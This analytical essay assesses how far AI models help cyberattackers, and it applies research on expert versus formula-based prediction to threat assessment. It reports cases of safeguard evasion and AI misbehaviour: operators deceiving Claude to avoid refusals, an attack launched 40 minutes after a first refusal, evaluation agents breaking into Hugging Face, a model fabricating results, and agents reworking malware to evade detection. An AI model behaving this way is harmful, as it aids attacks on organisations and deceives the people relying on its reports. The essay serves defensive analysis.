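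Attackers can also get clear feedback on whether they are evading detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malicious software and rework the software until the products no longer did. An attacker can't run the same kind of check on a suspicious human analyst. The argument about deception is therefore most convincing for long operations against alert defenders, and least convincing for mass crime against companies that respond slowly.

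### Companies gain from alarm

Some skeptics think alarming claims are partly marketing. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the AI critic Gary Marcus guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was probably not as bad as the company said. He also quoted a friend who said outsiders can't tell real concern from fear used as marketing. Marcus did not dismiss the danger, however, and he praised Anthropic for holding the model back and argued that governments should oversee such decisions.

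Stenberg had reached a similar view of the marketing after the first scan of curl. MalwareTech describes asking security researchers about alarming reports published under their names and learning that they disagreed with the conclusions their marketing departments had added. The press can exaggerate too. PromptLock was a New York University research project that nobody had used in a real attack, but news sites and vendors discussed it for weeks as the first AI-powered ransomware.

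An unsupported claim deserves little weight when a company has a commercial motive for making it, since the company might have made it whether or not it was true. The motive matters less when others can check the claim. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, pointed out that Anthropic had published cryptographic fingerprints of vulnerabilities it had not yet disclosed. Once the details are public, anyone can check them against the fingerprints, so a false claim would damage the company. Wiblin also noted that AISI's findings broadly agreed with Anthropic's, and that Firefox's monthly security fixes had risen from 25 in January to 423 in April. But he withdrew his earlier description of Mythos as able to break into almost any computer on Earth.

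Government agencies don't sell AI models, so their reports are a useful check on the companies that do, but the agencies have interests of their own. The NCSC's annual report in November came with plans for £130 million of AI defense programs, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

### Incident responders see little that is new

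Incident responders investigate break-ins, so they see what attackers did to real victims. The largest such source is Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Google Cloud's announcement of the report (2026) said that intruders had used AI inside networks but that 2025 was not the year when breaches became "the direct result of AI." Most successful intrusions still came from human mistakes and badly run systems. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), based on the security company's casework and on data from more than 625,000 customers, found that AI was speeding up familiar operations. It called the evidence for entirely new types of attack "limited rather than absent."

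These findings are credible, but they support a narrower conclusion than skeptics sometimes draw. An attacker who used a familiar method may still have needed AI because they lacked the ability or time to carry out the attack without it. Mandiant's data also ends in 2025, several months before Mythos Preview and almost a year before the Astra models.

Responders may also be unable to tell whether an intruder used AI, because a victim's records mostly show what the intruder did, not how they decided to do it. AI companies can see what users ask their models to do. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems to do the work, rather than for their technical skill. This data covers only one company's models and the users it caught.

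Some alarming statistics are as hard to interpret as the reassuring ones. CrowdStrike reported an 89 percent rise from 2024 to 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries." CSIS notes that most of these attacks used existing methods. The figure could also rise without any additional attacks, because CrowdStrike may count a gang's usual attacks once the gang starts using AI.

### The dispute over the 2025 espionage report

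The best-known case shows how hard it is to judge an incident from outside. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

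Many practitioners did not believe it, or did not think it mattered:

- Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get such obedience from models that frustrated everyone else, as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported.
- The researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the attackers had invented nothing new.
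- The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff," though he also called AI "a super boost," according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organizations check their networks for the same intruder. BleepingComputer asked for technical details and got no answer. The lack of indicators is the critics' strongest point, because without them nobody outside the investigation could test the claims.

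Whether a model complies depends on the setup around it, which is a fairly ordinary answer to Tentler's puzzle. Anthropic said the operators had deceived the model about the purpose of the work, and ARTEMIS avoided the refusals that stopped other agents using the same models.

Beaumont's point is correct, and Anthropic agreed that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools. But Anthropic drew a different conclusion from this than Beaumont did, seeing it as a sign that similar attacks could spread easily.

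Ars Technica asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. Five successes against 30 targets, for example, would be a rate of about 17 percent. But nobody knows how often the group would have breached the same organizations without AI, so the rate can't show whether AI helped. A low success rate also matters less when each attempt takes little labor. If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes fabricated results and the operators had to check them.

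The figure of 80 to 90 percent remains Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures the amount of work rather than its difficulty or importance. The broader claim that agents can carry out most steps of a real intrusion has much stronger support. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In one criminal case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data linked to more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Two government agencies described similar attacks that November.

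### The record from June to November 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warns that AI will transform cyber operations within months |
| July | OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| August | A free AI hacking tool called Artex appears online, and attackers start using it |
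| September 22 | Software makers have issued fixes at record rates since June, but observers have seen no comparable rise in attacks |
| November 3 | Experts have still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of weaknesses found |
| November 13 | The FBI warns that criminals and states are using Artex around the world |
| November 24 | The NCSC reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

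The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents could get into a real organization, though it does not show that criminals were using them this way. Vectra AI, which sells attack detection, notes that nobody was directing the agent's individual steps and that its safety filters were off. In Vectra AI's comparison of several attacks, the break-in took at least four days, while an attack by a person directing agents took under ten hours and an attack without AI took under 17 hours. The targets were different, so the comparison only weakly suggests that human direction still saved time. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations that summer, and Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means.

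Artex turns a general language model into an agent that can carry out much of an intrusion. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports the FBI's finding that it lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. That is not obviously faster than skilled attackers, whose average breakout time was already 29 minutes, although breakout time starts only after the first foothold. The more important change is in who can attack and how many targets they can handle.

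The FBI also found that attackers mostly ran Artex with cheap Chinese models rather than the strongest American ones. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, lists attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves stole the personal information of roughly 67,000 people. According to Martin, Artex was also reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

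*UK cyber agency warns of 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a November 24 NCSC post about incidents across several sectors. Some caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold for later use. The attackers used tools like Artex, many originally designed for red teams. The NCSC judged these tools quicker and more exhaustive than people working without them, and cheap to run at scale. But the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the agents used software that gave them no capabilities beyond a typical attacker's. The activity was also noisy and easy for defenders to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter.

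### "If AI is so capable, where are the attacks?"

Until November, skeptics could point to the lack of any visible surge. Bayes' rule shows how much this should have changed someone's mind. It updates a belief according to how probable the evidence is under each explanation:

P(large | no rise) = P(large) × P(no rise | large) ÷ [P(large) × P(no rise | large) + P(small) × P(no rise | small)]

"Large" and "small" stand for large and small uplift, and the vertical bar means "given." Suppose someone starts out 70 percent confident that AI gives attackers large uplift. They think that attacks would show no visible rise by September with probability 0.5 if uplift were large, and 0.95 if it were small. These are illustrative numbers, not estimates from data. The new belief is:

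0.7 × 0.5 ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.35 ÷ 0.635 ≈ 0.55

The missing surge should lower this person's confidence from 70 to about 55 percent. It supports the skeptics but is far from conclusive.

The result depends mostly on the 0.5. For someone who would almost certainly have expected to see a surge by then, and so uses 0.2, the estimate falls to 33 percent. With 0.8, it falls only to 66 percent. The choice depends on how well other explanations account for the lack of a visible surge. Wiblin suggests that safeguards may be working, most breaches may still be hidden, or attackers may be slow to change.

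A 2025 essay on the blog mbgsec questioned the first explanation, safeguards, because people kept finding ways around them and open models were catching up. CSIS's report on an attack against nine Mexican government agencies supports that doubt: the operator went from Claude Code's first refusal to a live attack in 40 minutes. Safeguards are a better explanation for the strongest models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models, though it could report only what it detected.

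Slow adoption has better support, much of it from the skeptics. MalwareTech argues that gangs ignore AI because their current methods work well enough. If so, a quiet period is better evidence of the gangs' habits than of what AI could do for them, and the probability of seeing no rise in incidents even if AI's potential help is large, P(no rise | large), should be well above 0.5.

The same rule applies to the NCSC's later report. Its probability now has to take the quiet summer into account. Suppose the chance of such a report by late November was 0.6 under large uplift and 0.2 under small uplift. Starting from 55 percent, the belief rises to:

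0.55 × 0.6 ÷ (0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2) ≈ 0.79

This person ends up more confident than at the start. The size of the increase depends on how likely the NCSC would have been to report a rise anyway:

| Chance of the report under large uplift | Chance under small uplift | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 55% |

Even if AI gives attackers only a small uplift, officials could have reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks for two reasons. They were looking harder for AI after the June warning, and existing attackers may have switched tools. If attacks hold steady at 1,000 a month and the share using AI rises from 5 to 25 percent, AI-assisted attacks increase fivefold. Martin's account of the NCSC post gives no count or baseline that would rule this out. But the FBI separately described unskilled people running several attacks at once, which is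 more than a change of tools. That makes the first row of the table more plausible than the last, even though both agencies were partly describing the same software.

### What incident records miss

Incident records include only the attacks that somebody notices. The Japanese summary of Mandiant's report, *M-Trends 2026 エグゼクティブ エディション* (2026), gives the median time between a break-in and its detection as 14 days in 2025, up from 11. Most detected intrusions are therefore found fairly soon, and ransomware gangs announce themselves, so hidden attacks are unlikely to explain why the records show no wave of ransomware.

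Delays in detection are a much better explanation for why espionage cases are missing from incident records. Google Cloud describes intruders who stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while organizations commonly keep their logs for only 90. A spy who broke in with an AI agent in August 2026 might not appear in any record until autumn 2027, and by then the evidence of how the break-in happened could be gone.

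Even when an attack is discovered, the role AI played in it often remains unknown. CSIS warns that AI can erase the habits of coding and language that investigators use to identify attackers. AI developers' records can supply some of the missing information, but not when attackers run open-weight models on their own computers. The FBI's alert says that researchers could see more than 1,600 Artex control pages from the internet, and that the true number of installations is probably much higher. But these figures count installations rather than attacks, and some of the installations may belong to legitimate testers.

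People can also wrongly blame AI for incidents. The FBI published its alert during a run of outages at Microsoft, US airports and several banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting any of the outages to the tool. Counting such events as AI attacks would show a surge that the evidence doesn't support.

Reports then take time to appear, because a victim has to detect the attack and decide to tell someone, and analysts have to see enough cases to recognize a pattern. The November record may show this delay. On November 3, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found weaknesses. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Both statements can be true because they describe different quantities, but attacks may also have been rising before officials could see it. The absence of reports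 is therefore weak evidence about the most recent two or three months.

### More attacks or new techniques?

The NCSC credited the AI tools with "an uplift in capability" but said the software those tools used offered attackers no new capability. Both statements can be true if AI mainly increased the number of attacks. An agent that searches a company's systems exhaustively and for little money can use old tools against old weaknesses that no person had time to look for. If AI had mainly given attackers new techniques, investigators should have found previously unknown weaknesses or break-ins they could not explain.

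The same explanation applies to noise. A criminal with thousands of possible victims can tolerate setting off alarms at most of them. Suppose a careful human team makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 4 percent of them, while an agent makes 1,000 attempts but succeeds in only 2 percent because it is so noisy. The team breaks into 4 organizations and the agent into 20. In Murray and colleagues' terms, efficacy uplift is 0.5, volume uplift is 10, and successful attacks increase fivefold.

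Some of the evidence concerns how likely attacks are to succeed, not only how many there are. The NCSC said that AI could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Finding such a key makes an attack on its owner more likely to succeed. The FBI noted that Artex sets off sensors but can move too fast for defenders to keep up. AI is therefore likely to make attacks somewhat more effective against organizations that are slow to respond, even when the methods are entirely familiar.

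Investigators are also more likely to find noisy attacks than quiet ones. If attackers launch 100 noisy attacks and 100 quiet ones, and defenders detect 80 percent of the noisy ones but only 10 percent of the quiet ones, 89 percent of the recorded attacks will be noisy. The November reports are good evidence that AI is increasing the volume of ordinary attacks, but much weaker evidence that nobody is using AI to develop new kinds of attack, especially among state espionage groups, which have the most reason to stay quiet.

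## What research on statistical and expert prediction says

An official who writes a threat assessment has to combine benchmark scores, trial results, professional tests and incident records into a single judgment. For about 70 years, psychologists have compared experts who do this kind of work in their heads with fixed rules, and the rules usually do at least as well. These studies compared ways of combining evidence, and a benchmark score is only one piece of evidence to combine, so the findings are not a reason to trust benchmarks over practitioners.

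### Formulas against experts

Clinical judgment means combining evidence in an expert's head, without a fixed rule. The term comes from clinical psychology, but it also applies to the judgment of a detective or a security analyst. Mechanical prediction, also called statistical or actuarial prediction, means combining evidence by a fixed rule or formula. To find out which is more accurate, researchers check predictions against the real outcome, called the criterion.

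*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with Pennsylvania's parole board, which considered prisoners with long sentences for release after half of their maximum term. Board members use clinical judgment if they read a file and form an impression of the prisoner, and mechanical prediction if they add up points for past convictions and similar facts in the same way for everyone. The criterion, or outcome being predicted, could be whether the prisoner commits another crime after release.

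The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison between clinicians and statistical formulas prominent with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as academic success and violent behavior. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

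In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared mechanical prediction with clinical judgment across 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Mechanical prediction was more accurate in 63 studies (46 percent) and clinical judgment in 8 (6 percent). The other 65 (48 percent) showed no difference. In his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the clinicians' share slightly lower, at no more than 5 percent.

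*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) combined 67 studies that compared predictions by mental health practitioners with statistical predictions. It calculated 92 effect sizes, which express the difference between the two methods on a common scale. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. In the most stringent group of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, they were 13 percent more accurate. The advantage depended on the type of prediction, the statistical formula used and how much information each method had.

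These differences are modest. Statistical rules match experts about as often as they outperform them, and they seldom do worse. In medical diagnosis, however, rules have rarely been superior to doctors' judgment in the few direct comparisons so far. Doctors and rules also tend to use different thresholds for a positive diagnosis, so one may miss fewer sick patients while the other raises fewer false alarms.

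Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in *Science* in 1989 that a fair comparison requires the expert and the formula to work from the same data, and requires researchers to test the formula on cases they did not use to build it. A 1966 review by Jack Sawyer included studies in which clinicians had interviews that the formula lacked, and it still found no evidence in the clinicians' favor. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, reviewed half a century of research and judged that Meehl's early conclusion had held up.

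### Why rules tend to win

Experts who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions, while a formula always gives the same answer. If an expert's variation is random, it lowers accuracy by a predictable amount:

Accuracy of the judgments = accuracy of the expert's underlying policy × √consistency

Accuracy here is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Consistency is the correlation between an expert's repeated judgments of the same cases. Suppose an expert's way of weighing evidence would correlate 0.50 with the outcome if applied with perfect consistency. If the expert's repeated judgments correlate only 0.6, the actual predictions will correlate about 0.39 with the outcome.

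Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that inconsistency makes expert judgments less accurate. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighted the test scores. In 26 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The usual size of this gain is less certain. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) argue in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for features of the studies' design.

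People also have trouble weighing measures on different scales. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the example of two graduate school applicants, one with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. To compare them, a judge has to know how much each measure varies among applicants and how well it predicts success, and most judges know neither. This can make their predictions less accurate than those based on a single measure. In a study of bankruptcy, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would fail, and they were right 74 percent of the time on average. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80 percent of the time, and only nine of the officers did better.

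Meehl blamed some of the clinicians' errors on neglect of the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the whole group. A rule that accounts for base rates will seldom predict a rare event with confidence, but an expert can do so after seeing a vivid case.

Base rates also limit how well rules can predict rare events. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (2021) pooled results from 102 models. They identified 44 percent of the people who went on to die by suicide and correctly put 84 percent of the others at lower risk. If 10 people in a group of 1,000 will die this way, such a model flags about 4 of them, along with 158 of the other 990. Fewer than 3 percent of its warnings are correct, close to the 2.8 percent that the meta-analysis found across 36 studies. Most warnings from a rule for predicting catastrophic cyberattacks would likewise be false,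 even if the rule worked fairly well, so officials would need responses that take little enough money and effort to use many times for each real catastrophe.

### Equal weights

Formulas usually get their weights from regression, which chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes found that equal weights often do just as well. In his best-known example, the psychology department at the University of Oregon wanted to predict how its faculty would later rate 111 graduate students. The measures were exam scores, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, compared with 0.38 for a regression formula and 0.48 for an equally weighted sum.

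The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale changed from year to year. Its 95 percent confidence interval is therefore wide, from about −0.24 to 0.56, and this comparison alone can't show that equal weights beat the committee. Similar results in other studies strengthen the case. The table gives correlations with the criterion from four of the studies Dawes summarized.

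| Prediction | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

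Even random weights beat the judges, as long as each measure counted in the right direction. Regression was clearly better than equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases for 11 test scores, or about 78 per score. For the grades, there were 90 cases for 10 measures. Dawes notes that regression may need 15 to 20 cases per measure before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. By that estimate, an assessor with five indicators of cyber risk would need 75 to 100 cases with known outcomes to estimate useful weights.

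Averaging works because measures that predict the same outcome partly cancel each other's errors. Dawes's formula for the correlation between an equally weighted average and the criterion can be written as:

Correlation = M × v ÷ √(M + M × (M − 1) × c)

How well a combination of measures predicts an outcome depends on the number of measures, their average correlation with the outcome, and their average correlation with one another. Three measures that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another have a combined correlation of 0.44 with the outcome. Ten measures that also each correlate 0.3 with the outcome, but 0.9 with one another, have a combined correlation of only 0.31. Ten benchmarks of exploit development may therefore add less to an assessment than one benchmark, one professional test and one count of incidents.

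The rule can be very crude. Dawes and a colleague predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they fought, and all 12 unhappy couples fought more. In later studies, the difference correlated 0.40 with happiness in Oregon and 0.81 in Texas. The Texas couples rated their happiness after keeping the tally, which may have influenced their answers. Harford (2026) also points out this risk in *The surprising power of simple predictions*. Incident responders could similarly attribute more attacks to AI after hearing that a powerful model has come out, which would make the model's benchmark score seem to predict AI attacks better than it does. They should classify each incident before they look at the scores.

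### A toy ranking

Equal weighting makes sense only after an assessor standardizes the measures by expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The invented scores below describe two AI models.

| Model | Exploit benchmark | Professional tests | Use in recorded attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

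Model A has the most impressive single result, but model B ranks higher because it is well above average on every measure. If the other two measures are weighted equally, A ranks higher only when the benchmark gets more than 48 percent of the total weight. People can therefore disagree about the exact weights and still agree on the ranking.

This method exaggerates small differences on saturated benchmarks. Suppose five models score 98, 99, 99, 99 and 100 percent. The standard deviation is about 0.6 points, so the model with 100 percent gets a standardized score of about 1.6, slightly higher than A's outstanding result in the table. A lead of one percentage point would count as a major one. Assessors should drop a benchmark once models saturate it.

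An average also lets a high score make up for a low one, which doesn't suit the steps of an attack or the factors of harm, because those multiply. An assessor can instead add the logarithms of the scores, which gives the logarithm of their product. A score close to zero then lowers the total sharply.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the movies tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, so anyone who knows about the injury should overrule it.

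Cybersecurity has such facts. For example, OpenAI's safety filters kept GPT-5.5 from making any progress on ExploitGym. An assessor who knows that a group can use only the filtered version should not predict the group's success from the unfiltered score. News that it had found a reliable way around the filters would be an equally decisive reason to use that score.

In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling helps only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the cases the expert changes. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an expert reverses 10 of its predictions. If the expert has no special insight, the formula was probably right in 8 of those 10, and accuracy falls to 74 percent. If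 the expert does have insight and the formula was right in only 2 of them, accuracy rises to 86 percent.

An organization can find out which kind of expert it has by asking the expert to write down the decisive fact before the outcome is known, and then counting how often the expert's change to the prediction was right. Others can check a fact such as "He has broken his leg", but not a general feeling that this case is different.

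### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions were often right, expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes skilled only when cues have a stable relationship to what happens next and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. An intensive care nurse, for example, can learn to notice that a baby is developing an infection. Long-term political forecasters get neither regular patterns nor quick feedback, and in Philip Tetlock's research the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

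A person can be an expert at one task and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise" and consider normal. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. So whether to trust practitioners depends on the task they are judging. Kahneman and Klein did not study cybersecurity, so the ratings below are inferences from their conditions, not findings.

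| Who | Task | Regular environment? | Quick, clear feedback? | Trust in unaided judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | Judge whether a weakness is usable | Yes | Yes, the attempt works or fails | High |
| Penetration tester | Judge how many weaknesses remain | In part | Rarely | Low |
| Penetration tester | Judge how much AI helps attackers in general | No, the models keep changing | Rarely | Low |
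| Incident responder | Work out how an intruder got in | Mostly | Often, if the logs survive | Fairly high |
| Incident responder | Tell whether the intruder used AI | Unclear | Almost never | Low |
| Incident responder | Judge whether attacks are rising nationally | In part | Slow and incomplete | Low to moderate |
| Forecaster of AI progress | Predict benchmark scores a few months ahead | In part | Yes, but on few models | Moderate |
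| Forecaster of AI progress | Predict the harm from AI attacks years ahead | No | No | Very low |

The test on Stanford's network supports the first two rows. The professionals made almost no false reports, but each one missed most of the weaknesses that the group found. Working alone, each would have had little idea how many weaknesses there were.

Penetration testers who use AI every day get quick feedback on how well it works for them, so their experience is good evidence about the model and harness they use. It is much weaker evidence about what criminals could do with a newer model, because predicting that is a different task, even though the subject seems the same.

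Incident responders also work in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a "wicked" environment, where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early 20th-century doctor who often felt that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected the patients and confirmed his own predictions. Responders don't cause the attacks they investigate, but quiet attacks rarely reach them, so hundreds of cases could make a responder very confident that AI attacks are noisy, even if quiet ones were common.

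The main difficulty for forecasters of AI progress is that they get few chances to learn. A weather forecaster can check a prediction every day, but only a handful of leading AI models come out each year. Forecasters also learn little from predictions too ambiguous to be clearly wrong, such as Booz Allen's about "most models."

Confidence does not help separate good judgments from bad ones. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. An analyst who reads five news articles based on the same company report may feel more sure after the fifth than after the first, despite having no new evidence. A practitioner's sense that something is unfamiliar deserves more attention than their confidence. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to spot an anomaly as a mark of expertise, because the expert is comparing the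 case with patterns learned from many others. An experienced responder who says they have never seen an intrusion like this one may be giving valuable evidence, even if they can't predict next year's attacks.

### Does the result transfer to cyber threats?

In the studies that Meehl and his successors reviewed, researchers had many similar cases, the same kinds of information about each, and a criterion they could measure. Kahneman and Klein list what someone needs before replacing judgment with an algorithm. Threat assessments of AI meet few of these requirements:

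- **The right list of variables.** The four factors of harm are a good start, but nobody has direct measures of them all.
- **A reliable, measurable criterion.** Total cybercrime damage is too uncertain to serve as one, and so is AI's part in most attacks.
- **A body of similar cases.** There are thousands of ordinary ransomware attacks to learn from, but few documented intrusions in which agents did most of the work.
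- **Benefits that justify the cost.** This is the easiest requirement to meet, since a simple scoring system costs little compared with a serious breach.
- **Stable conditions.** New models and defenses can change the relationship between a measure and the outcome within months.

Exam results help predict success in graduate school, but researchers know this only because they compared the results with how students later did. Nobody has yet compared benchmark scores for a large set of AI models with the harm that attackers went on to cause using those models. Until someone does, giving benchmarks most of the weight is a clinical (informal) judgment, even though the scores are numbers.

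A skeptical practitioner who concludes from the benchmarks and incident reports that little has changed is also combining evidence without a rule. The research gives no reason to expect this kind of judgment to be more accurate than a simple average of the same evidence.

Narrower questions come closer to the conditions of the original studies. One is whether attackers will exploit a particular published weakness within 30 days. Investigators can often observe the answer, and there are thousands of weaknesses to learn from. Another is whether an agent that passes a certain cyber range will also take over a client's network in an authorized test. This question also has a clear criterion, but researchers would need many more such tests. If rules succeeded on questions like these, the total harm from AI would still be uncertain, but researchers would learn which benchmarks predict anything outside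 the laboratory.

Even a successful rule might predict poorly. When Dawes recommended a formula for admissions, a dean objected that it correlated only 0.4 with later ratings, against 0.2 for the committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing." Squaring these correlations shows that the formula explained 16 percent of the variation in ratings and the committee 4 percent. Dawes replied that 16 percent is better than 4, and that nobody had shown the other 84 percent to be predictable.

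### Practitioners supply the observations, and a rule combines them

Experts are still essential for identifying what to look for. Dawes argued that people are good at this but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, doctors recorded what they saw in each tissue sample and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined their recorded observations did predict survival, so the doctors had seen the important signs but had not known how to weigh them.

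A formula can predict well even when its inputs are imprecise. In an early study of psychiatric patients who received shock therapy, a formula based on rather vague impressions, of the kind that psychiatrists formed every day, clearly outperformed the hospital staff. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, similarly argue that clinicians add useful information and that a mechanical rule is the best way to combine it.

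An agency could apply this by having incident responders fill in a short form for every case. The form might cover how long the intruder took to get from first access to control, how many organizations the same intruder attacked at once, whether alarms went off, and whether any method was unfamiliar. Responders can answer these questions from what they saw, whereas to judge whether AI is changing cyberattacks in general, they would have to combine everything in their heads. The agency would standardize the answers and average them with results from benchmarks and professional tests, using a rule it had written beforehand. Some inputs will still be numerical estimates from experts, and their quality depends partly on how the agency collects them.

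A dispute in Denver shows how this can work when nobody can measure the criterion. In 1974 the city's police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an armed person from firing back. Civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the policy question from the technical one. Policymakers said they cared about stopping effectiveness, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three points without recommending one. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The city council accepted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them.

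The outcome shows that the procedure can settle an argument, although Dawes reports no data on whether injuries fell. The weights also mattered less than they might have, because all but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some alternative, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. The dispute over AI and cyberattacks has a similar confusion of roles, with technical experts arguing about policy and officials about particular models. Elected officials are the right people to decide how much a rare disaster matters compared with thousands of small frauds, while practitioners are better placed to judge how quickly a typical company notices an intruder.

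### What if the world keeps changing?

The best argument against using rules here is that AI changes too fast for them. A rule fitted to past data is reliable only if the future resembles that data. After only three months, AISI had to revise its estimate of how fast AI's hacking skills were growing, and the next leading models exceeded the new trend too. A rule built on RAND's trial of chatbot users would have predicted that AI helps novices little with hard challenges, which was no longer safe to assume once novices could use agents. Companies can also train their models for a popular benchmark, raising scores without a matching increase in danger.

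This objection is strong against fitted weights but weaker against equal weights, which are not estimated from old data and so can't go out of date in the same way. Equal weights require only that a higher score on each measure still points to more danger. That can also fail. For example, scammers may prefer clumsy emails to well-written ones. But a measure's direction is likely to stay the same for longer than its exact weight.

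Change also harms expert judgment, since experts learned their intuitions from the same past. Nearly all the experience of a responder with 15 years in the job comes from attacks by people. By Kahneman and Klein's account, fast change removes the regularity that skilled intuition depends on, so such change can't justify going back to unaided intuition. An expert may notice that something has changed before a rule would detect it, which is a good reason to keep people in charge of the rule. Kahneman and Klein recommend this too, but warn that people become less alert when an algorithm does the work.

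When conditions change, an explicit rule's failures are also easier to see. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a set of reading notes updated in 2025, points out that a formula is public, so people can control and improve it. Every quarter, an agency could record the rule's prediction, its experts' predictions and any broken-leg facts, then compare the predictions with what happened. If one measure in the rule stopped predicting anything, the agency could replace it and keep the others. If nobody recorded an expert's reasoning, the expert could be wrong for just as long, and it would be hard to tell afterward which part of the reasoning had failed.

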